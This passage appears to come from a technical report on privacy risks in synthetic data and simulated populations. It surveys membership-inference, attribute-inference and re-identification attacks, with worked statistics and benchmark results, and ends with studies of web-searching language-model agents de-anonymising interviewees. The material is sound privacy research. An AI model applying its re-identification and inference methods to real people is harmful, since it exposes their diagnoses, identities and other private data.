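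A term is positive when the target and the clinic differ from the population in the same direction. If 50% of the population and 53% of the patients wear glasses, the term for a target who wears glasses is 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015.

If the target isn't a patient, the clinic's deviations are independent of the target, and the terms average zero. If the target is a patient, their record is one of the n behind each share and moves the share by (y − p)/n. This adds (y − p)²/n to the term, or p(1 − p)/n on average. If we assume for simplicity that p(1 − p) has the same value v for all d attributes, a patient's score averages dv/n.

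Outsiders' scores vary by chance. The share q varies around p with a variance of v/n from one group of n people to another, so each term has a variance of v × v/n. If the attributes are independent, the variances add up to dv²/n, which gives a standard deviation of v√(d/n). The gap between patients and outsiders, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

(dv/n) / (v√(d/n)) = √(d/n).

With 100 patients and 1,000 attributes, each present in half the population, patients score 2.5 on average and outsiders score 0. The standard deviation is 0.79, so the gap is about 3.2 standard deviations. No single share reveals whether someone is in the data, because one patient moves it by half a percentage point and chance moves it by about five. Over 1,000 attributes, however, the patient's effect grows 1,000-fold, while chance variation grows only about 32-fold, the square root of 1,000.

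| People in the group | Gap with 1,000 attributes, in standard deviations | Correct answers in the coin-flip game |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 56% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 52% |

A "yes" from the test is much less reliable when few of the people tested are in the data than when half of them are. If the clinic's 100 patients live in a town of 100,000 and the attacker tests everyone, the test will correctly flag about 94 patients and wrongly flag about 5,700 other people, so a "yes" will be right less than 2% of the time. It will be right much more often for an employer who tests one employee they already strongly suspect is a patient. Searching a whole town requires more attributes. With 10,000, the gap between members and non-members is 10 standard deviations, and false alarms practically disappear.

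Adding errors to the shares raises the number of attributes an attacker needs, but does not make the attack impossible. Dwork and colleagues find that with exact shares, the attacker needs roughly n attributes and a reference sample of about n people. If the published shares are off by as much as 25 percentage points on average, the attacker needs roughly n² attributes, or about 10,000 for the clinic, but only one random person for comparison. The attacker checks whether the target resembles the published figures much more than that person does. The guarantee is weaker, since the attack may identify only one or a few members. The attack also fails if the data holder publishes the population's shares instead, because those contain nothing about the patients.

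With 30 yes-or-no attributes and 100 people, the gap is only 0.55. But a builder who wants realistic agents will also match the two-way tables for all 435 pairs of attributes. If the attributes are independent, each pair's count works as another attribute in the test, so the test has 465 attributes and the gap rises to √(465/100), or about 2.2.

Synthetic agents leak the same signal with some sampling noise. If the attacker has m agents drawn from the shares instead of the shares themselves, the gap is divided by √(1 + n/m). For the clinic with 1,000 attributes, the gap falls from 3.2 to 2.2 with 100 agents, but only to 3.0 with 1,000 agents.

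### Genomes and location counts

The test comes from forensic science, where Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) wanted to find out whether a suspect had contributed to a DNA sample mixed from many people (*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*). At each of about 500,000 places where human DNA commonly varies, they measured whether the suspect's DNA was closer to the mixture or to a reference population, and then added up the differences.

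They tried this on mixtures they had made, including pools of 41 and 47 people. Some mixtures also contained DNA from 184 others, so a person being tested made up as little as about 0.2% of the total. The test identified everyone in the mixtures of more than 40 people, with no false positives. It worked as well with only 50,000 places in the genome on the mixtures they rechecked. In simulations, 50,000 places were enough to find someone who contributed a thousandth of the DNA, which fits the formula, since √(50,000/1,000) is about 7.

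Two limits of the test also apply to attacks on personas. The reference population must have the same ancestry as the mixture, or the test will partly measure ancestry. Similarly, an attacker who compares a neighbourhood's agents with national averages would flag any typical resident of the neighbourhood. The test also flagged relatives of people in the two-person mixtures. This causes errors, but it also lets an attacker use a parent's DNA to test whether someone is in a mixture.

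Geneticists had been publishing pooled frequencies partly to keep individuals from being identified. As Dwork and colleagues recount, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by changing the rules for access to these statistics from studies they fund.

Counts of people by place and time have a similar structure. Hourly counts for 100 places over one week come to 16,800 numbers, although they are far from independent, since people tend to stay where they are and repeat their routines. In *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017) were the first to study membership inference on such data. They trained a classifier to tell counts that included the target from counts that did not. On two mobility datasets they found a serious threat, whose size depended on the attacker's prior knowledge, the number of people counted and the length of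 time covered.

One version of their attack assumes that the attacker has earlier sets of counts and knows which ones included the target. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (2024) calls this unrealistic, because the attacker would need hundreds of labelled sets and no one has a reason to publish the labels. It also notes that crowds in large cities move in very regular ways across places and periods, which helps an attacker estimate normal counts.

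### Attacks on synthetic records

DOMIAS, an attack by van Breugel and colleagues, makes a comparison for synthetic records similar to the one between the clinic and the population. It divides the density of synthetic records around the target by the density of real people there. Earlier attacks used only the synthetic density, but a cluster of synthetic 40-year-old office workers may reflect how common such people are. The ratio is high only where a kind of person is more common in the synthetic data than in the population, as happens when the generator has fitted particular records too closely.

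In tests on California housing data, DOMIAS beat the earlier attacks, mostly because it used a reference sample of real records. It did better when the generator had trained on fewer records or for longer, and when the attacker had more synthetic records. In a private dataset of about 40,000 heart-failure patients, DOMIAS was significantly better at identifying members of a distinct minority, patients taking a certain type of blood-pressure drug, than members of the general group. Most of the older attacks made this minority look safer. With large training sets, every attack's average score fell to nearly 0.5. The researchers warn that an attacker could still identify a few people with confidence, and that a failed attack does not prove that the data is private.

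Shadow modelling takes more computation. The attacker runs the same type of generator on many datasets, half with the target's record and half without, and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart. This usually takes a separate set of real records from the same population, which an outsider may not have for, say, a hospital's patients. *Synthetic is all you need* (Guépin, Meeus and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that doesn't need these real records. The attacker trains a second generator on the published synthetic records and builds the shadow datasets from that generator's output.

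| What the attacker has | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate real records from the same population | 77.1% |
| Unlimited output from the generator | 65.5% |
| Only the published synthetic records | 62.8% |

These figures are averages over two generators and two census datasets, with each release built from 1,000 records. The targets were the ten records in each dataset that were farthest from their neighbours, so people with more typical records would be harder to detect. The attacker still needs the target's record and must know the type of generator. *MIA-EPT* (2025) makes similar assumptions about the generator, but it predicts each attribute of a record from the others and treats unusually small errors as evidence of membership.

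*Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* (Golob, Pentyala and colleagues, 2024) presents MAMA-MIA, the attack most relevant to simulated people. It targets generators that work by preserving margins, and relies on their fairly predictable choice of which tables to preserve. The attacker runs the generator about 50 times on samples of population data, notes which tables it chooses, and stops each run before it produces any records. For each table, the attacker divides the share of synthetic records that match the target by the share of the population that does, then adds up these ratios, giving more weight to tables the generator chose often.

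The researchers tested three generators that use differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the output and so limits membership inference. A number called ε sets the limit, and smaller values mean stronger protection. The table gives AUCs on 1,000 demographic records with 15 attributes each, at ε = 10, next to those of a leading shadow-modelling attack that used 4,000 shadow datasets.

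| Generator | MAMA-MIA | Processor time | Shadow modelling | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST | 0.614 | 14 minutes | 0.599 | 1.8 days |
| PrivBayes | 0.578 | 11 seconds | 0.565 | 6.4 hours |
| Private-GSD | 0.612 | 6 minutes | 0.498 | 8.9 days |

An AUC of 0.61 indicates a small leak, equivalent to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations in the frequency test. Results varied by about 0.1 between trials, so for MST and PrivBayes the two attacks are about equally accurate and MAMA-MIA's advantage is speed. With 10,000 records, attack accuracy fell for MST and Private-GSD but hardly changed for PrivBayes, whose tables can cover up to five attributes. If a builder documents which internal tables the agents match, the attacker doesn't need the 50 trial runs.

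MAMA-MIA won the 2023 SNAKE contest, where each target was a household of at least five people whose members were either all in the data or all out of it. At ε = 10, on 10,000 records, it scored 0.79 against MST and 0.71 against PrivBayes, where random guessing scores 0.5. The runners-up scored 0.60 and 0.62. Averaging the scores of five people cancels out much of the noise, so a household is easier to detect than one of its members.

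Attacks have improved quickly. In a contest at the 2020 NeurIPS conference, no entrant beat guessing on even half of the datasets. Ward and Wang (2025) later ran the largest benchmark of such attacks in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*. They found that no single attack is always best, and that combining several gives more reliable results. So if one attack fails, the data holder has learned little about whether others would succeed.

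### Why distance to the nearest real record is a poor test

Many data holders skip these attacks and instead measure how close the synthetic records come to real ones, reasoning that a synthetic person who closely resembles a real one may be a copy. According to *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024), many software libraries and companies use this measure, called "distance to closest record".

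The frequency test shows how a release can leak without containing any such copies. An agent drawn one attribute at a time from the clinic's 1,000 shares differs from an outsider on about 500 attributes and from a patient on about 495. No agent closely resembles anyone, but with a large enough file of agents, an attacker can estimate the shares and use them to infer who the patients are.

Yao and colleagues tested the common version of the distance score, under which a synthetic dataset passes if it is no closer to the training records than a separate set of real records is. In seven of nine combinations of generator and dataset, every synthetic dataset passed this test and two related ones. Shadow modelling still exposed many of the people behind these datasets. In one combination, the researchers attacked all 1,000 people in the source data and reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for 200 and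 at least 0.8 for 54.

The most exposed person in their study, with an AUC of 0.94, was the only one in the full dataset whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". Generators trained with this person's record produced someone from that country in 92% of the synthetic datasets, and generators trained without it never did. The distance score did not detect this because country is only one of 15 attributes, and the synthetic people from the Netherlands were otherwise unlike the real one.

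Distance measures can also raise false alarms. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that two people may share a profile by chance, so an exact match does not prove that a generator copied anyone. Deleting the matches can weaken privacy further. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) explains that an attacker with a large enough synthetic dataset would notice that a plausible profile never appears, and could conclude it belongs to a real person in the source data.

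This problem undermines a claim in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi, 2025). The paper describes a membership attack that clusters synthetic records, takes the most central record of each cluster, and counts a success when that record lies close to any real record. On two datasets, two ordinary generators scored roughly 45–60%, while two with differential privacy stayed below 10%. But the centre of a dense cluster will lie close to many real people, including people whose data the generator never saw. The researchers trained every generator on the full dataset, so they had no outsiders for comparison and could not measure a memorization gap, which is how much better an attack does on people in the source data than on similar people outside it. The attack also doesn't determine whether a given person was in the data. Its scores show that the higher-scoring generators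 produce realistic records, which we would expect with or without a leak.

*Aim High, Stay Private* (2025), by contrast, concludes too readily that synthetic health data generated with ε = 10 resist membership inference. Its evidence is a weak, distance-based attack that failed on eight records, which adds little to the formal limit that differential privacy already gives. MAMA-MIA found small leaks at the same ε in data from other generators.

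### What raises the risk for agents built from logs

The formula √(d/n) suggests that a large shop's aggregate statistics pose little risk to most of its customers. If a customer group contains 100,000 people, even 1,000 independent attributes give a gap of only 0.1. A small shop with 300 visits, divided into five clusters as in Shopify's pipeline, has about 60 visits per cluster, so the same number of attributes gives a much larger gap. Logs also make it easy to create many attributes, since every product, search term and hour of the day can become one. The main practical obstacle for the attacker is knowing the target's values for these attributes. A partner who shares an account or a company that handles the payments might know enough.

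Inferring membership takes far fewer attributes when the target is unusual. Suppose the target has three independent traits that each occur in one person in 1,000, and statistics for a group of 100 people show all three. If the target were not in the group, each trait would have about a 10% chance of appearing in the statistics, and all three would appear in fewer than one in 1,000 such groups. For the person from the Netherlands, one trait was enough.

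People who contribute many events also stand out. Suppose 100 shoppers make ten visits each, and a builder averages 30 shopper attributes over all the visits. The gap for any one shopper is √(30/100), or 0.55. If one of them makes 100 visits instead, that shopper accounts for 9% of all visits, and their gap rises to about 5.5. Counting each shopper once would remove the difference, but Shopify's pipeline clusters visits, so frequent customers have more influence.

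Published attack results may understate this risk because most of the attacks treat each row as a separate person. *Finding Connections* (2026) studies synthetic data with several linked tables, such as customers and their transactions. The main test of attacks on such data was the MIDST contest at SaTML 2025, a conference on machine learning security. According to the paper, attacks so far have not managed to use the links between tables, which would let an attacker combine the evidence from all of one customer's transactions.

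## Attribute inference: a leak, or knowledge of the population?

In attribute inference, unlike membership inference, the attacker knows only part of the target's record, usually the quasi-identifiers, and uses the release to predict a hidden attribute such as diagnosis or income.

A correct prediction does not necessarily show a leak. Francis and Wagner describe an attacker who uses a dataset of professions to infer the sex of the construction workers in it. The attacker always answers "male" and is right 98% of the time. Anyone who knows that most construction workers are men could do as well without the dataset, so the attacker's success is not evidence that the dataset fails to protect the people in it.

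### A smoker and a table cell

*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) tells a parable about a smoker called Mary. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would rise even if she hadn't taken part, because the study would have reached the same conclusion. In a study of 10,000 smokers, one person's record changes the measured cancer rate by at most a hundredth of a percentage point. Population inference means learning about a person from a pattern that would hold even if nobody had collected that person's data.

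Now suppose one cell of the clinic's table covers its six female patients aged 70 to 74 in the northern postcode, and all six have diabetes. A neighbour who knows that one of these women attends the clinic can learn her diagnosis from the table without knowing which of the six cases is hers. Researchers call this a homogeneity attack.

Without her record, the table would have shown five out of five women with diabetes. If 30% of such women have diabetes and the six cases are a coincidence, the other five diagnoses are no evidence about hers, so the neighbour's best estimate would have been 30%. Her own record raised it to 100%. Such a coincidence occurs in only about 0.07% of six-person cells (0.3⁶), but a chain of clinics that publishes 10,000 such cells should expect about seven.

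The cell may also reflect a real pattern. If the clinic's northern branch mainly treats diabetes, five cases out of five would already have made the neighbour almost certain, and her record added little. The same published cell can therefore produce a leak or a population inference. To find out which, we have to compare what the attacker learned with what they would have learned without her record.

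### Whether a correct guess breaches privacy

Researchers also disagree about whether a population inference can breach someone's privacy. The contribution view holds that only the effects of a person's own data count. Its defenders argue that a data holder owes protection to the people whose records it holds, and can fail them only by publishing something that depends on those records. They hold that a general pattern does not depend on any one record, since a different sample of people would show it too, so the prediction about Mary is not a breach, however accurate or unwelcome it is. They add that if it were a breach, every useful study of people would be one.

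*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) disputes the privacy concern raised in a paper on redrawing electoral districts. That paper predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million North Carolina voters from their names and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with census data protected by differential privacy as with the older data, and the paper concluded that the new method might not protect everyone. Bun and colleagues call such prediction science rather than a privacy compromise, because the predictor had learned how names and places relate to ethnicity, and its answer about a person can change when that person moves across the country.

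The opposing view, which we can call the exposure view, is that a correct guess about something sensitive harms the person it is about, whatever its source. It goes back to the statistician Tore Dalenius, who held that a disclosure occurs whenever a release lets someone determine the value of a person's attribute more accurately than they could without it. An insurer who is confident that someone has an illness will treat that person the same way whether the confidence came from their record or from a thousand other people's. The insurer also could not have made the guess without the release. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (Cormode, 2010) gives the example of a genetic study that costs millions. No attacker would run one to learn about a single person, but anyone can build a predictor from its published results.

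Cormode tested such a predictor on a census-like survey of 30,718 adults. He added noise to the survey's counts, as differential privacy requires, and built a simple classifier from the noisy counts. The noise hid each person's contribution but was much smaller than the patterns in the whole population. The classifier predicted occupation and marital status about as well for people he had left out of the data as for people in it. It was at least 80% confident about the marital status of roughly a quarter of people. In some of his tests, such confident guesses were right 85% of the time.

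The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff calls the interest at stake "predictive privacy". He defines a violation as predicting sensitive information about a person from many other people's data, against that person's will or without their knowledge. *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination* describes predictive privacy and differential privacy as being in conflict.

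Both sides agree that Mary's premiums rise and that they would have risen without her data. They disagree about whether privacy is a duty that a data holder owes to the people in its data, or a condition that a person can lose through anyone's data. Dalenius's standard is unworkable as a rule for data holders, because any release that people can learn from will improve somebody's guess about somebody. Those guesses can still do harm. For a builder of simulated people, the remedy depends on the source of the guess. If the guess relies on the person's own record, the builder can remove the record or blur its effect. If it relies on a pattern in the population, the builder has to withhold the pattern or restrict what clients do with it.

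### Filling in the blanks

The contribution view is most persuasive when everyone already knows the pattern. Statisticians have long filled gaps in surveys by imputation, which picks the value of a missing attribute t with the highest probability Pr(t | v) given a person's known attributes v. An attacker with enough data from the same population can do the same without any release.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested whether earlier attacks on machine learning models do better than imputation. They trained neural networks on 50,000 census records and on 50,000 hospital records from Texas, then used the attacks to guess attributes such as the patients' ethnicity. The best of the existing attacks and their variants guessed ethnicity correctly 74% of the time, compared with 72% for always guessing the more common answer.

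They then gave the attacker a more realistic task, picking the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 candidates. About 28% of the patients were Hispanic. The table shows how many of the 100 choices were right, depending on how many similar records the attacker already had.

| Records the attacker already has | Imputation without the model | Attack using the model's answers | Attack using the model's internals |
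|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

When the attacker had 5,000 records, the model hardly helped, because the attacker already knew the pattern. With 50 records, imputation did no better than picking patients at random, but access to the model's internals doubled the success rate. The attacker had learned about the population from the model. Training the model with differential privacy did not prevent this, which fits Cormode's result. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that population inference is a real risk when the distribution is not already public, and that dismissing it as mere science is a mistake.

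Any measure of attribute inference therefore needs a baseline, and a weak baseline makes a release seem to leak more than it does. Francis and Wagner point to a 2014 study, which concluded that a model for choosing doses of the drug warfarin leaked patients' data. The study's attack did 22% better than a simple baseline, but only 3% better than the same attack on patients whose data the model had never seen. Francis and Wagner propose a stricter baseline: for each target, the best predictor they can train on the original data with that person removed. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), an audit of synthetic data, instead trains its baseline on a separate set of people from the same population, whose data the attacker never gets to use.

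### A guess from a process that never saw the target

A baseline can also hide a real leak. *Data Reconstruction* (Cohen, Kaplan et al., 2024) illustrates this with a collection of images in which about half are the Mona Lisa and the rest are photographs of ordinary citizens. An attacker who "recovers" the Mona Lisa has learned nothing, since everyone knows it is in the collection. But if we compare every attacker with the best blind guess, the baseline is almost 100%, and even an attacker who recovers a citizen's private photograph cannot beat it.

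Their solution is to make each attacker its own baseline. The data holder draws a dataset S from the population and publishes a release computed from it. The attacker looks at the release and makes a claim. A referee checks the claim against S, and also against T, a fresh dataset from the same population that played no part in the release. The release is safe if, for every attacker,

Pr(claim is true of S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(claim is true of T) + δ,

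where ε and δ are small numbers that set how much slack to allow. Cohen and colleagues call this property Narcissus resiliency, after the youth in Greek myth who fell in love with his own reflection, because the attacker competes with itself.

Under this test, the claim that smokers get cancer more often than other people does not count against the release, because it is true of both S and T. The claim that the clinic's six women aged 70 to 74 in the northern postcode all have diabetes is true of S, but if the rate among such women in the population is 30%, it would be true of fewer than one in 1,000 fresh datasets. A release that supports the claim would then fail the test. If the northern branch mainly treats diabetes, the claim will often be true of T as well, provided T also has six such patients, and it counts much less against the release.

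The test is not very informative about attackers who already know a great deal. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) extends it to cover them. In a version of their example, 100 patients each answer 40 yes-or-no questions at random. For each patient, the clinic publishes a row showing only whether the two answers in each of 20 pairs agree. Nobody can work out any single answer from this release. But an attacker who already has a patient's 40 answers can check whether they fit one of the published rows, and a stranger's answers would fit only about once in 10,000 times, so the release permits membership inference. An attacker with a list of candidates could pick out the real patients and seem to have recovered their records, but the answers came from the list. Kaplan and colleagues therefore count as recovered only what the attacker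 could not have known from the start.

Snoke (2026), in *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?*, points out that when the original data cover a whole population, there are no outsiders from whom to build a comparison dataset. Snoke concludes that deciding which inferences are acceptable is a matter of policy. Francis and Wagner's baseline could still help, since it requires only the original data with one person removed.

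Randomising the secret is another way to isolate the effect of a person's own data. In *DeSIA*, Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) replaced everyone's sensitive attribute with a random value before computing any statistics from a file of census records. No pattern in the population can predict a random value, so any success beyond chance must come through the published counts. They released fewer counts than there were people. Their attack first uses a solver to check whether only one value for the target is consistent with all the counts. If several are, it estimates which is most likely. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm in 1,000, the attack identified 14% of the true cases. The attacker must know a lot, including all the target's other attributes and that nobody else in the data has the same combination. Still, the result shows that a small set of exact counts can expose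 some people's own answers without imputation.

### What the largest benchmark found

Golob and colleagues give the broadest picture, testing fourteen attacks on thirteen methods. Their five datasets are a 1994 US census extract, 1940 census records from Arizona, a diabetes health survey, a survey of business owners and Californian housing data.

To avoid rewarding the attacker for guessing the most common answer, they weight each correct guess by n / count(v), where n is the number of people and count(v) is the number with value v. They then divide the attacker's total by the largest possible total. At the clinic, a correct guess of diabetes would earn 100/30 = 3.3 points and a correct guess of no diabetes 100/70 = 1.4. An attacker who always answers "no diabetes" is correct for 70% of patients but scores 50%. With C possible values, always guessing the most common one scores 100/C per cent.

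The methods work in quite different ways:

- Cell suppression deletes records with rare profiles and publishes the rest unchanged.
- Rank swapping exchanges values between similar records.
- TabDDPM is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records step by step.
- Synthpop generates one column at a time and predicts each from the columns before it.
- TVAE and CTGAN are neural networks, and ARF uses random forests, which combine many decision trees.
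- MST adds the noise required by differential privacy to a selection of small tables and fits a joint distribution to them.

The first column of figures in the table below gives the strongest attack's score on 10,000 people from the 1994 census extract. The attacker knew six demographic attributes and guessed the other nine. Always guessing the most common answer scored about 10.5. The other columns come from a second experiment on 1,000 people, in which the attacker knew everything except whether a person's income was high or low, and a blind guess scored 50. Golob and colleagues ran the same attacks on people inside and outside the source data to measure the memorization gap.

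| Method | Nine hidden attributes | Income, people in the data | Income, people outside it | Memorization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 53.1 | 92.8 | 72.8 | +20.0 |
| TabDDPM | 40.4 | 86.4 | 72.9 | +13.5 |
| Synthpop | 30.7 | 73.7 | 72.1 | +1.6 |
| TVAE | 27.6 | 63.3 | 63.4 | −0.1 |
| Rank swapping | 26.7 | 81.4 | 68.3 | +13.1 |
| CTGAN | 24.9 | 51.2 | 50.7 | +0.5 |
| ARF | 23.8 | 65.9 | 63.6 | +2.3 |
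| MST, ε = 1 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 54.7 | +0.2 |

Synthpop and TabDDPM expose people outside the data almost equally, at 72.1 and 72.9. TabDDPM exposes people inside the data much more than Synthpop does, because TabDDPM has memorized some of them. Cell suppression and rank swapping also have large gaps between people inside and outside the data, because they publish real records or parts of them. The other gaps are not statistically different from zero. The gap ranged from −0.1 to +2.1 across the six methods with differential privacy, at both ε = 1 and ε = 1,000.

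At ε = 1,000, MST adds very little noise, yet its gap was only 1.0. This suggests that fitting small tables limits memorization on average even when the noise does not, which is reassuring for people who build agents from margins. Copying whole survey records, as GTA does for its Berlin agents, is closer to cell suppression. But membership attacks found leaks in MST's output at ε = 10, so people can be exposed even when the gap is near zero.

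Attack scores also depend on the size of the dataset. With the health survey, one attack's score against TabDDPM fell from 75.1 to 47.7 as the data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 people, probably because the model memorized each person less. The gap of 13.5 therefore probably overstates the risk for large datasets. The score against cell suppression rose from 58.6 to 87.1, since more profiles in a larger dataset are common enough to escape deletion.

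### Who is exposed

The memorization gap is an average, so it can be small even when a few people are badly exposed. Golob and colleagues therefore scored each person separately. Before running any attack, they also identified the 10% of people with the most unusual visible attributes.

Against TabDDPM, the attack scored 3.4 times as high on these unusual people as on everyone else. It scored 8.4 on American Indians and Alaska Natives, who made up 1.1% of the data, and 1.2 on White people. Few synthetic records share a rare profile, so those that do tend to come from one real person. Cell suppression, by contrast, had deleted many of the rarest records, so the attack scored only 4.1 on American Indians and Alaska Natives, compared with 29.8 on White people and 61.0 on Black people. With MST, no group's score was more than about 1.5 times the average. The small groups contain only about a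 hundred people each, so their exact scores are uncertain, but each method's overall pattern held across different attacks.

An audit that tests for only one kind of leak will miss some exposed people. About a third of the people behind TabDDPM's records were more exposed than the typical person to either a membership attack or an attribute attack, but not both. The membership attack tended to find ordinary people with a near-copy in the release, while the attribute attack tended to find unusual people whom the generator had modelled well without copying.

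### What the attacker knows

Which attributes the attacker knows matters more than how many. On the census extract, a random-forest attack scored 12.5 when the attacker knew three attributes, barely more than a random guess. With six it scored 28.0, because these included strong predictors of the rest, and with ten it scored only 30.7. When the researchers held the number at six and replaced demographic attributes with facts about employment and working hours, the score rose from 24.2 to 27.8, a larger gain than going from six attributes to ten.

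An attribute helps an attacker only if it predicts the hidden attribute and the attacker doesn't already know something equivalent. The census extract records education twice, once as a category and once as a number, so an attacker who knows the category can recover the number with a score of 90. Knowing someone's exact age as well would add almost nothing. In the business survey, a firm's sector and size predicted fairly well whether it offered health insurance or a pension, but they did not predict its payroll well.

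The useful attributes also vary between populations. In the health survey, demographic attributes were better predictors than behavioural ones, the reverse of the census extract. Increasing the number of known attributes there from four to sixteen raised the random-forest score by only 1.6 points. A builder who assumes that outsiders know only age, sex and postcode may therefore misjudge the risk. For simulated shoppers, knowing what a customer usually buys may help an attacker more than knowing the customer's age.

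### A faithful population is a predictor

Simulated people make imputation easy for anyone who can filter them, such as the employer who wants to know an employee's diagnosis. With the contractor's estimates, 13 of the 60 younger simulated patients (22%) and 17 of the 40 older ones (43%) have diabetes. The employer can use these rates to estimate the employee's chance of having diabetes even if the employee never visited the clinic, and filtering on more attributes brings the estimate closer to certainty.

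Builders cannot remove an attacker's ability to infer attributes without making the simulated population less useful. A common test of synthetic data is to train a classifier on it, for instance to predict income, and see how well it does on real people. An attacker who wants to know someone's income does the same thing. As Golob and colleagues note, every better method of imputation is also a better attack. Across nine generators, those that scored higher on the usefulness test also tended to be easier to attack, though with only nine the trend could be due to chance. Builders still have some choice, because releases that match the real data equally well on simple measures can differ a good deal in how much they reveal.

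The harm depends on who already knows the pattern. A company's logs, unlike published census tables, may contain relationships that nobody outside the company knows, such as which purchases go with a high tolerance for price rises. Agents built from the logs can reveal these relationships. The client is then like Jayaraman and Evans's attacker with only 50 records, who had the most to gain.

An inaccurate simulated population does not solve the problem either, because someone can lose a job over a wrong guess as easily as over a right one. If all 30 of the clinic's diabetics were over 65, the contractor's agents would lead the employer to suspect 22% of younger patients of having diabetes when none of them has it.

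The builder controls which attributes appear together in a profile. Nobody can look up diagnoses in a population with no diagnosis column, although a record of buying insulin would indicate diabetes almost as well.

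## Re-identification: can a simulated person point to a real one?

In re-identification, an attacker starts with a record that has no name and finds out whose it is, whereas an employer who guesses an employee's diagnosis starts with a known person and looks for a missing fact. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) note in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* that attackers identify records rather than people, since the person behind a record already has a name. Re-identification is more complicated with simulated people because the record may not belong to anyone.

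### Three kinds of match

Suppose a client browsing the contractor's simulated patients finds a 71-year-old woman with diabetes in the northern postcode. The electoral roll lists only one woman of that age there, Anna Berg. Whether the client has learned anything about Berg depends on where the profile came from.

If the contractor copied her row from the patient table, the diagnosis and everything else in the profile are hers. GTA's Berlin agents also start as copies of survey rows without names.

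If a contractor fits a simulated patient's profile to tables so detailed that only one list of patients agrees with them, the profile is a reconstruction of a real patient's record. Its diagnosis is that patient's diagnosis, even though the contractor never saw her record. The attack on the 2010 census reconstructed individual records from published tables.

If the contractor drew the age, sex, postcode and diagnosis from a broad fitted distribution, the profile matches her by chance. She is still the only 71-year-old woman in the postcode, so the profile can be linked to her name just as easily, but the diagnosis only reflects how common diabetes is among women like her.

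The profile looks the same each time, but only a copied or reconstructed one depends much on Anna Berg's own record.

### How few facts pick a person out

A few ordinary facts are often enough to identify the person in a real record. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that the combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth is unique for 87% of Americans. A rough calculation shows why. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations. If a ZIP code has 10,000 residents spread evenly over these combinations, the chance that a given resident's combination is unique is about e^(−10,000/58,400), or 84%.

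Records of behaviour are just as distinctive. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users under pseudonyms, and journalists identified one woman from her searches. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes two more cases. Researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public IMDb profiles using a handful of films, and others found that four records of a person's place and time are enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile-phone dataset.

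In 2019 Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye published a statistical model that estimates how likely it is that a record matching a person actually belongs to someone else with the same attributes. They calculated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Data holders used to argue that such matches were uncertain because a dataset covered only a sample of the population.

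All these studies start from real records. With simulated people, uniqueness makes it easier to identify the person behind a copied or reconstructed record, but it also makes a chance match more convincing. If a client finds exactly one real person who fits an invented profile, there is no other candidate to make them doubt the match.

### Agents that look for the name

Attackers used to need a second table in a matching format, or hours of detective work, but language-model agents can now start from ordinary prose. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, gave 24 of the interviews with scientists to agents that could search the web. The agents linked six interviews to specific published works, and in some cases to a single person.

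Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists and judged nine identifications correct and two wrong, though they could only check by hand. For a test with known answers, they took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the direct identifiers, and gave the agent a summary of each user's posts. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who link their accounts publicly may reveal more in their posts, so the success rate for someone trying to stay anonymous is probably lower.

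*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to simulated people. Wen and Li chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and extracted facts from the web pages they had linked to. A language model then wrote interviews in which speakers who fit these facts discussed using AI at work. Wen and Li removed names and other direct identifiers. Human readers could not tell these interviews from real ones.

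The five best agent configurations identified the right person for 47–48% of the interviews. Without web access, three models identified 15–28% from what they had learned in training. The dialogue was invented, but the facts described real people, so these personas were in effect copied records written as prose. The agents are also improving quickly. On 143 interviews that at least one agent had traced, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the subjects, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%.

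Attackers succeed much less often when they cannot choose targets who have a lot of public information about them. Wen and Li searched for all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviewees and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counts 53 re-identifiable interviews in the same data, including some that an agent had traced only to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors.

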